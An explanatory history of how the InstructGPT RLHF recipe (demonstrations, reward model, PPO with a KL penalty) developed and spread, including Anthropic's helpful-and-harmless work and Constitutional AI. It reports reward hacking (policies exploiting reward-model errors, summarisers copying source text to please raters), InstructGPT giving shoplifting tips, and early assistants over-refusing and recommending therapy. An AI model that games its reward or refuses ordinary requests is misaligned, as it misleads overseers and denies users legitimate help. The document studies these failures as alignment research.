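# How the InstructGPT training recipe spread to other AI developers, 2022 to 2023

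## How does the InstructGPT pipeline work, and where did its parts come from?

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI described in March 2022. OpenAI built them by further training GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, on example answers written by about 40 paid contractors and on the contractors' rankings of the models' answers. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to earn high scores from a second model trained on human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in three stages, and OpenAI used much the same stages for ChatGPT later that year. By the end of 2023, Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese developers had published assistants with related training. Some kept all three stages, while others dropped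 or replaced one.

Most of the recipe was public before OpenAI's 2022 paper, so other developers who used it did not necessarily get it from that paper. A developer who trained a reward model in 2022 could have taken the idea from InstructGPT, from 2019 and 2020 papers on summarising text, or from a 2017 paper on video games that DeepMind researchers helped to write.

### What a base model does

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. During training it processes passages from the internet, and after each passage the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. The trained model can extend any text in a plausible way. To get an answer from it, a user has to write the beginning of a document in which the answer would naturally come next. A typical prompt for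 GPT-3 listed several questions with their answers and ended with an unanswered question. Practitioners call this a few-shot prompt.

A plain request lacks that form, and on the web one instruction often follows another, as on a school worksheet. Ouyang and colleagues give examples of how GPT-3 responded to such requests. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it added three more story assignments. When given a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list, it added the next step of the recipe, the baking time. When asked about the purpose of a variable in some code, it listed four multiple-choice options without choosing one.

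The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 answered the question about the code properly about half the time. It could do many such tasks with careful prompting, but it didn't do them reliably by default because next-token training gives requests no special status. The three stages address this gap.

### Supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations

OpenAI hired its contractors through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, the researchers checked how often each candidate agreed with them on which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. They also graded the candidate's own answers to a few sensitive prompts. Those who passed wrote demonstrations, which were the answers they thought a good assistant should give.

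Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a base model further on example prompts, each followed by a sensible answer. It uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but the new training text makes a response the most plausible continuation of a request.

The contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts for this stage. OpenAI needed them to do so because customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, which handled them badly. Some of the contractors' tasks were arbitrary, some came with several worked examples, and some were based on what people had said in their applications for access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained a first instruction-following model on this material and opened it to customers in early 2021. Customers who tried it in the Playground, a web interface, then supplied prompts for the later rounds, under a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The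 researchers kept at most 200 prompts per user, removed personal details from the training prompts, and put all of each user's prompts in either the training or the test data.

The set contains fewer than 13,000 distinct instructions, because the researchers made several training examples from a single instruction by attaching different worked examples to it. The demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens on contractor-written prompts and 88 on customers' prompts.

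The model began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, as judged by the usual measure, loss on held-out data. Ouyang and colleagues still trained it for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving, and they chose the final version using scores from the reward model built in the next stage.

### The reward model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), by an OpenAI team that overlapped with InstructGPT's, had already described a weakness of training on demonstrations. The next-token loss does not distinguish between a serious error, such as an invented fact, and a trivial one, such as the choice between two synonyms. It also trains the model to imitate every demonstration, including the poor ones. People can tell good answers from bad ones, and the second stage collects those judgements directly.

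InstructGPT's training relies on preference comparisons, in which a person judges which of two or more answers to the same prompt is best. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The comparison training set had 33,207 prompts, about 80% of them from customers, and roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts.

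From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. It is a language model with its last layer replaced: where the original layer puts out a probability for every possible next token, the new one puts out one number. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (6B) for InstructGPT models of every size, since training at 175 billion was unstable and expensive. For one prompt, the loss is

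$$L = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad s_w = r_\theta(x, y_w), \quad s_l = r_\theta(x, y_l)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred in a pair, and y_l is the one ranked lower. The reward model r_θ, with parameters θ, gives these answers the scores s_w and s_l. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The sum runs over all the pairs in one ranking, and the fraction in front turns it into an average. Training then averages the result over the prompts.

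If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.2 and the other 0.4, the difference is 0.8. σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person would choose the first answer, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Had the contractor chosen the other answer, the predicted chance of that choice would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and training would have adjusted the two scores much more strongly in the opposite direction.

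The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. Because this makes the zero point arbitrary, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

Pairs of answers to the same prompt resemble each other. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each answer appeared in several separate updates. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update prevented this and reduced computation. To test whether the reward model had learned more than the tastes of particular contractors, the researchers split the contractors into five groups, trained on four groups' choices and tested on the fifth's. The reward models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on.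 Two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

### Reinforcement learning with PPO

The last stage involves no human labellers. The training set consists of 31,144 customer prompts with no answers or labels. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update changes the model. Training ran for 256,000 such rounds, so each prompt came up about eight times.

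This kind of training reinforces whatever raises the score, including answers that people dislike but the reward model overrates. Stiennon and colleagues had measured this on summaries. They trained several models to different degrees against one reward model and asked people to judge the output. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training the reward model's scores kept rising while people's ratings fell. In the most heavily trained models, the scores ran opposite to human preference. A reward model is trained on a limited range of answers, and its scores are unreliable outside that range.

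The remedy is a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) With the penalty, and one further term, the quantity that InstructGPT's training maximises is

$$E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi^{RL}_\phi}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{RL}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{RL}_\phi(x)\right]$$

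Here π^RL is the model in training, and π^SFT is the supervised model it started from. The logarithm compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues give β as 0.02 and γ as 27.8 in their appendix.

With the penalty coefficient β at 0.02, an answer that scores 1.2 but has drifted 15 nats (units of natural logarithm) from the supervised model earns 1.2 − 0.02 × 15 = 0.90. An answer that scores 1.0 and has drifted 2 nats earns 1.0 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.96, so training favours it despite its lower score. A drift of 15 nats means the trained model gives the answer about 3.3 million times its former probability, but in an answer of 100 tokens, each token has become only about 16% more likely on average. The penalty is fairly weak at this setting, since one point of reward offsets 50 nats of drift. Human ratings were highest with β around 0.01 to 0.02, and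 poor with β at 0 and at 2.

The last term, weighted by γ, adds ordinary next-token prediction on text from GPT-3's original training data. For each batch of reinforcement learning, OpenAI computed an update from this text and added it to the reinforcement learning update. The researchers call this variant PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" without qualification means a PPO-ptx model. Plain PPO sets γ to 0. PPO-ptx used eight passages of the original text for every reinforcement learning episode, which doubled the training time.

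OpenAI started PPO from a separate supervised model, rather than the first-stage model that the three-stage summary suggests. It trained this separate model for two passes over the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text mixed in, and also used it as the fixed reference for the KL penalty.

A developer can repeat the second and third stages by collecting new comparisons of the latest model's answers, training a new reward model on them and running more PPO. OpenAI did this to a limited extent, but most of its comparisons came from supervised models. Training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

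### What the training achieved

Contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 ± 3% of the time. Part of that gap came from GPT-3's need for a well-made prompt. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best few-shot prompt, but even with a good one in front of every request to GPT-3, contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time.

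InstructGPT won 73.4 ± 2% of the time against the 175B model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the full pipeline beats its first stage, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning made the difference, because the later stages also used tens of thousands of extra prompts, mostly from customers. A fair test would compare InstructGPT with a model fine-tuned on more demonstrations, collected for the same money as the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues wanted a baseline like this in 2020 but couldn't afford to collect the data.

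InstructGPT also made up information less often on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a given text, where the answer should use only information from the input. Contractors found made-up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. The researchers pooled model sizes for these figures because they had too little data. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When instructed to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it did no better, and when instructed to be offensive it did much worse. It showed no improvement over GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

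OpenAI trained the models to please a group of contractors and then asked the same contractors to judge them, which could have inflated the preference figures. Ouyang and colleagues also asked a second group, who had produced no training data, and this group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts came from people who were using an early InstructGPT, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

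The most informative comparison for judging the data used FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions attached. The researchers fine-tuned 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and the T0 model 79 ± 4%, and even the plain supervised model, trained on 13,000 prompts, did better than both. The likely reason is that the collections didn't match what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, and classification and question answering about 18%, but academic collections lean heavily towards the latter because a computer can mark them.

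InstructGPT still had failures that are relevant to the traits later assistants share. It offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

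InstructGPT gave tips on shoplifting when a user asked for them. The contractors had prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. These three criteria were close to the "helpful, honest and harmless" criteria proposed by Anthropic researchers. OpenAI left training the model to refuse harmful requests for later work, and warned that a model might learn to refuse innocent requests as well.

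InstructGPT was trained on the preferences of a small group. In a survey that 19 contractors answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. OpenAI usually had a single contractor judge each comparison, following guidelines its researchers had written. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the preferences of these contractors, themselves and OpenAI's customers, and they do not claim that these are the right people to ask.

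### The alignment tax and how PPO-ptx reduced it

An alignment tax is a loss of performance on other tasks caused by training a model to be a better-behaved assistant. OpenAI ran into one early. Its first PPO models did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, two tests of reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, and on translation from French to English. The pretraining term was the response. These are the scores for the 175B models, on scales where higher is better:

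| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (v2) | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuAD (v2) | no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag | no examples | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
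| French to English | no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

With a few worked examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx reversed nearly all of the losses. Plain PPO lowered the SQuAD score by almost 18 points, and PPO-ptx recovered them all. PPO-ptx also beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, and finished 2 points below it on DROP and 3 below it on translation. It did less well without examples. On DROP, fine-tuning on demonstrations alone had already lowered the score by nearly 12 points, and PPO-ptx recovered almost none of them. The abstract's phrase "minimal performance regressions" fits the few-shot results much better than the zero-shot ones.

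Strengthening the KL penalty, which also holds the model near its starting point, did not remove the losses on SQuAD and DROP. The researchers raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the normal value, on the 1.3B model with GPT-3 as the reference, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty acts only on answers to customers' prompts, so it does nothing directly to preserve skills that those prompts seldom call on, whereas mixing in the old training text keeps training them. Even with that text mixed in, longer training brought back some of the losses. When the researchers doubled the number of rounds on the 1.3B model, its scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and fell slightly below.

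OpenAI had a reason to care about losing a few points on academic tests, a loss known as an "alignment tax." Ouyang and colleagues argued that developers might not adopt a method with a high tax, because they would have an incentive to ship the more capable model without it. They saw RLHF's low tax as good for its adoption.

### The papers of 2017 to 2020

Ouyang and colleagues say that their method follows the 2020 summarisation paper and its predecessor, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). Both build on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint paper from OpenAI and DeepMind. Paul Christiano is an author of all four papers. Jan Leike, who was at DeepMind in 2017, co-led the InstructGPT team. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, is an author of the three papers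 before InstructGPT.

| Paper | Supervised stage | Comparisons for the reward model | Reinforcement learning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | none | pairs of short video clips | A2C and TRPO, no KL penalty | Atari games, simulated robots |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | preparation or variant only | best of four texts | PPO, KL penalty | two writing styles, summaries |
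| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | yes, on Reddit users' own summaries | pairs of summaries | PPO, KL penalty | summaries |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | yes, on commissioned answers | rankings of four to nine answers | PPO, KL penalty, pretraining term | customers' prompts of many kinds |

The 2017 paper supplied the central idea. A person watches two clips of a game or a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A neural network learns to score behaviour so that its scores predict those choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the game player or robot to earn high scores. The scoring network uses the same formula as InstructGPT's reward loss, but with the scores summed over each clip. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical method for turning pairwise choices into a scale. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess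 ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They trained the Atari players with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler algorithm than PPO, and the robots with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), PPO's immediate predecessor.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) deliberately left out demonstrations because it aimed to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot perform. For example, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. With 700 comparisons per task, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of standard robot tasks. Atari games were harder, and on Qbert the player never got past the first level when real people gave the feedback. Stopping the comparisons early also caused problems. In Pong, a player trained only on early comparisons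 sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies.

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons with demonstrations in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They noted that comparisons carry little information when the clips all show similar, poor play. The same reasoning supports InstructGPT's order of stages, since a reward model would learn very little from a ranking of four texts that all ignore the request.

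Ziegler and colleagues moved the method from games to language. They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and introduced two parts that InstructGPT kept, PPO and the KL penalty. They credit the idea of the penalty to earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. In the writing tasks, contractors judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vividly descriptive, so the penalty also had to keep passages coherent and on topic. People preferred passages from the model tuned with 5,000 comparisons to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

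Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models were what the researchers called "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The contractors preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts, and they also preferred the text's first three sentences to the human-written summaries. The researchers had told them to penalize inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is easy to check for accuracy. The reward model learned the contractors' preferences, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

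A side experiment in this paper used all of InstructGPT's stages in order, fine-tuning one model on human-written summaries and then training it with a reward model and PPO. This model copied far less of the source text than the one trained without the supervised stage, but it made more mistakes. On Reddit posts, the researchers judged 11 of its 30 summaries accurate, against 26 of 30 for the other model. Contractors preferred the version without the supervised stage 80% of the time on Reddit posts and 74% on news. These results gave little reason in 2019 to think that a supervised stage was essential.

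By 2020 the order of stages was in place. Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, trained a reward model on 64,832 comparisons, and ran PPO with a KL penalty for diverging from the supervised model. InstructGPT used the same reward loss and penalty, but adapted the loss to longer rankings. In response to the copying episode, the team also collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to check, and kept in touch with the contractors through a shared chat room. Contractors then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. People preferred the 1.3B model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. InstructGPT's headline result, that a small tuned model could beat a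 much larger one, thus had a precedent on a single task two years earlier.

The main change in 2022 was a wider range of prompts. The 2020 paper had suggested that the method would suit any task where people can compare outputs, including dialogue. With InstructGPT, OpenAI tested that on its customers' prompts, which included requests for stories, advertisements and translations, and questions about code. No existing dataset had good answers for such a mixture, so OpenAI had to commission demonstrations. It also added the pretraining term, because a model for general use needed to keep its other skills. The customers' prompts were used mostly after the supervised stage. They made up four-fifths of the reward model's training prompts and all of PPO's.

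In 2022, the algorithms were easy for other developers to obtain. Ziegler and colleagues had released code for reward modelling and fine-tuning, and Stiennon and colleagues had released their comparisons. The prompts were harder to get because OpenAI had collected them through a commercial service that already offered an early version of the model.

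## Did Anthropic copy InstructGPT or reach RLHF on its own?

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, had no customers whose prompts it could train on, so it paid people to hold conversations with its models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., April 2022) describes the results. Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters using preference comparisons, a reward model and PPO, as OpenAI had done, but without supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations.

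Anthropic probably didn't copy InstructGPT. Its researchers were well into their work on RLHF when OpenAI's paper appeared, and they took the method from the same earlier papers that InstructGPT built on. But they didn't reach RLHF independently of OpenAI, because some of them had helped develop it there.

### Dates and people

Anthropic posted its paper on 12 April 2022, 39 days after OpenAI posted the InstructGPT paper. By then Anthropic had collected about 160,000 comparisons. Only 22,000 of them came from the last phase of collection, which took about five weeks. The rest came from two earlier phases, so the project must have begun well before March.

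*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021) supports the same conclusion. It shows the chat interface that Anthropic was already using to collect human feedback, and it tests ways of training reward models for later reinforcement learning. Its loss function comes from the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Bai and colleagues (2022) say they followed the 2020 summarisation paper for reinforcement learning. They describe InstructGPT as similar recent work and don't credit it with any part of their method.

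The staff links are just as clear. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers, led development of Anthropic's reinforcement learning systems. Tom Brown, who co-wrote the first two of those papers and was first author of the GPT-3 paper, led the engineering. Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT before leaving OpenAI, and the InstructGPT paper lists her as a co-author and Anthropic as her current employer.

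Jan Leike and Jeff Wu of the InstructGPT team commented on drafts of both Anthropic papers, and Ben Mann and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic commented on a draft of OpenAI's. At least three people at Anthropic therefore knew about InstructGPT before OpenAI posted the paper, so the 39-day gap is weak evidence of when the ideas reached them.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

Anthropic's clearest influence on OpenAI was its definition of an aligned AI system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, often shortened to HHH. Askell and colleagues, who proposed it, credit Askell with the idea and say they chose the three words because they are memorable and cover most of what people want from such a system.

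In the researchers' account, a helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for missing details, and suggests a better approach when a request is ill-informed. An honest one gives accurate information and states its confidence accurately, so that, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It must also be honest about its own abilities and not just imitate a humble expert. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. The researchers acknowledge that these aims can conflict and that people in different cultures disagree about what is harmful.

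Ouyang and colleagues used Anthropic's "helpful, honest, harmless" (HHH) language to state their goals and a similar framework for evaluation, while describing the Anthropic paper as concurrent work. They measured truthfulness instead of honesty because they couldn't compare a model's answer with what it "believed". They also stopped asking contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, because that required too much guessing about how someone would use it. Since InstructGPT's training put helpfulness first, HHH affected how OpenAI described and tested its models more than how it trained them.

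### Context distillation in place of demonstrations

Anthropic's first assistant was a base model with a prompt placed before every conversation. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, between a person and an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two researchers wrote the prompt without much planning. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but models with this prompt often avoided harmful behaviour.

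A prompt of this length uses up part of the limited text that a model can process at once, and adds computation to every answer. Context distillation trains the model to behave as if the prompt were there. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\left(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\right)$$

Here C is the prompt and X is a passage from a large body of text. The original model p₀ predicts each token of X with C placed before X, and the model in training, p_θ, learns to make the same predictions without C.

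Ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt would have a different effect. Askell and colleagues give the example of a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given this list as a prompt predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on it predicts more lists like it, which start at 1.

For the April paper, Anthropic drew half of the passages from its pretraining data and half from questions and answers on the Stack Exchange websites. It recorded the original model's 50 most likely next tokens at each position and trained the new model on 350 million tokens to match their probabilities. The distilled model was nearly as good as the prompted one, which contractors preferred about 53% of the time in the 2021 tests.

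Bai and colleagues say that this step is much more like prompting than like InstructGPT's supervised stage. That is reasonable, since Anthropic wrote 14 conversations, while OpenAI used nearly 13,000 training prompts with answers. But both steps gave reinforcement learning a starting model that already answered like an assistant, and both produced a model whose answers people could compare. When Anthropic began collecting data, the distilled model was the only one available.

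### Pretraining the preference model

Anthropic calls its reward model a preference model. Askell and colleagues had compared training a model to imitate the better of two answers with training it to score the better one higher. Scoring worked much better on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as judging summaries, but made little difference on tasks with a right and a wrong answer, such as judging whether code passes its tests. Most requests to an assistant are of the first kind, which gave Anthropic a reason to spend money on comparisons. However, the experiments only measured how well models recognised good answers, not how well they wrote them.

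Good comparisons are expensive, so Anthropic first trained the preference model on judgements people had already made online. The data included answers on Stack Exchange, comments on Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that other editors had quickly reverted as vandalism. This stage, which the researchers call preference model pretraining, comes after ordinary language-model training and before fine-tuning on the crowdworkers' comparisons. It uses millions of pairs, while the fine-tuning uses thousands or tens of thousands. The loss for each pair is the same as InstructGPT's.

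The pretraining worked best when the researchers turned rankings into labels. If people preferred answer A to answer B, the model learned to score "GOOD: A" above "BAD: A", and "BAD: B" above "GOOD: B". After fine-tuning on 500 pairs from a new task, models pretrained this way were about 5 percentage points more accurate than models pretrained on the rankings themselves. With 5,000 pairs, the advantage fell to about 2 points. Labels probably worked better because a model trained on Reddit's rankings has to unlearn them before it can learn different ones. With 500 pairs, pretraining on the mixed web data clearly helped models above about a billion parameters but did little for smaller ones.

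### Two sets of comparisons

About 80% of the comparisons came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and most of the rest came from Upwork. At each turn of a conversation, the worker wrote a message, saw two replies and chose one, and the conversation continued from that reply.

In the helpfulness task, workers asked the model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic trained the preference model to give the more harmful reply the lower score.

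| Phase | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | the reply, usually out of 16, that a preference model scored highest | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | none |

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them by how well they wrote. The researchers hoped that varied data from many conversations would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set. The researchers' own judgements matched the workers' only about 63% of the time. The workers seldom checked facts, and they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

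Anthropic published the helpfulness comparisons with the paper and the harmlessness comparisons later. Bai and colleagues argue that developers should share such data openly and keep it separate from commercial data, since a company that trains on its users' text can cite user privacy as a reason for secrecy. They hadn't used any customers' text, which made their data easier to release. Meta and Alibaba later used the data for their own assistants.

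### Reinforcement learning and weekly retraining

Anthropic trained the context-distilled model against the preference model using PPO with a KL penalty. It set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's. The KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely reached 0.1 points. A 0.1-point difference in score means a 52.5% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. The researchers suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

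The training prompts were 137,000 conversations from the comparison data and 369,000 prompts generated by a language model given about ten good human examples. Training worked about equally well with either kind of prompt.

Anthropic tested when training would begin to exploit the preference model's errors, as it had in the 2020 summarisation work. It split its comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half, then trained assistants against one preference model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the exploitation had begun.

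Anthropic blamed a shortage of high-scoring answers in the data. To fix this, about once a week it collected new comparisons of the latest assistants' replies, added them to the old ones, and retrained both the preference model and the assistant from scratch. To check that the gain came from better data rather than more data, it trained one assistant on 44,000 comparisons from the base phase of data collection and another on the same number drawn equally from all three phases. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. OpenAI had done little of this repeated collection and retraining, but Anthropic made it central to its method.

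Anthropic's researchers list further differences from InstructGPT. Their preference models had up to 52 billion parameters, while OpenAI's reward models had at most 6 billion. They also trained for harmlessness and studied its conflict with helpfulness, and they didn't mix pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. They conclude that the only essential steps are collecting human feedback, training a preference model and reinforcement learning. Their results show that a developer can build a good assistant without thousands of written demonstrations. But they never trained a version with demonstrations, so they don't know how much demonstrations would have helped.

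### Results

Crowdworkers preferred the RLHF models to the context-distilled ones, and preferred the models with weekly updates to those trained only on the first two phases of data. Anthropic also hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations, removed the last reply from each, and had its models write a new one. To avoid picking unusually good examples, the researchers generated 17 replies and used the one their preference model ranked in the middle.

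The crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model's reply to the writer's about 57% of the time. They preferred the reply of a model trained only on helpfulness 51% of the time, although workers rated that model as the more helpful of the two in ordinary conversations. Given this inconsistency, the models and the writers are probably best treated as roughly equal. Bai and colleagues also noted that many of the writers' questions were easy, and expected a capable human assistant to do better in real use.

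RLHF lowered the scores of small models on standard tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than their base models when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. The researchers call this improvement an "alignment bonus", in contrast to the alignment tax that OpenAI had reported.

The two results only partly conflict. OpenAI's largest losses were in reading comprehension and translation, but Anthropic's main tests covered general knowledge, common sense and predicting the last word of a passage. The results do conflict on HellaSwag, which both companies used. Plain PPO lowered the score of OpenAI's largest model, while RLHF without any pretraining text raised the scores of Anthropic's large models.

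The preference model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. A short argument explains why. Suppose training changes the model by a small amount δ. The divergence starts at zero, its lowest possible value, so for small changes it grows with δ². Nobody had optimised the starting model for the score, so the score grows in proportion to δ itself:

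$$\Delta r \propto \delta, \qquad D_{KL} \propto \delta^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta r \propto \sqrt{D_{KL}}$$

Doubling the gain in score therefore takes about four times the divergence. The relation held for much of the training, which suggests that RLHF had changed the models only modestly. By a rough comparison, the final assistants' replies were about as good as, or better than, the highest-scoring of 64 replies from a distilled model. Bai and colleagues conjecture that the square-root relation marks the range in which training concentrates a model on behaviour it already had rather than teaching it new skills.

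### The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness

A preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at choosing the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance at choosing the more helpful one. Each model's training led it to prefer the wrong reply on the other task, because a reply that fully answers a dangerous request is both more helpful and more harmful.

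Training on both sets reduced the conflict, especially in large models. When the researchers gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their usual weight, the smallest preference model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness and the largest lost 1.5%.

The assistants showed the same conflict. Those trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Some early versions trained on both sets overreacted to anything slightly sensitive and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

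Bai and colleagues blamed part of this on how they had collected the data. Red-teamers always chose the more harmful reply, so conversations got steadily worse and the data contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request. An assistant could score well on these prompts by saying it couldn't answer, which is much easier to learn than being helpful. The researchers wanted an assistant that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan, a role they compared to a hostage negotiator's. They reduced the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and recommended that other developers ask workers to choose the best reply rather than the most harmful one.

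### Constitutional AI and the first Claude

Anthropic returned to the problem of evasive answers in December 2022. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human judgements of harm with those of a language model guided by a short list of written principles, called a constitution. The method also added the supervised stage that the April recipe had left out.

In this first stage, a model trained only for helpfulness answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. Asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app. The researchers then ask the same model to criticise its answer using a principle chosen at random from a set of 16, and to rewrite the answer. Its new answer is that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The model does this four times for each prompt. Anthropic then fine-tunes a base model on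 the rewritten answers, together with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

The second stage follows the earlier recipe, except that a language model makes the harmlessness comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and the comparing model receives them with a principle and a multiple-choice question about which is better. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the training label. Anthropic combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as before.

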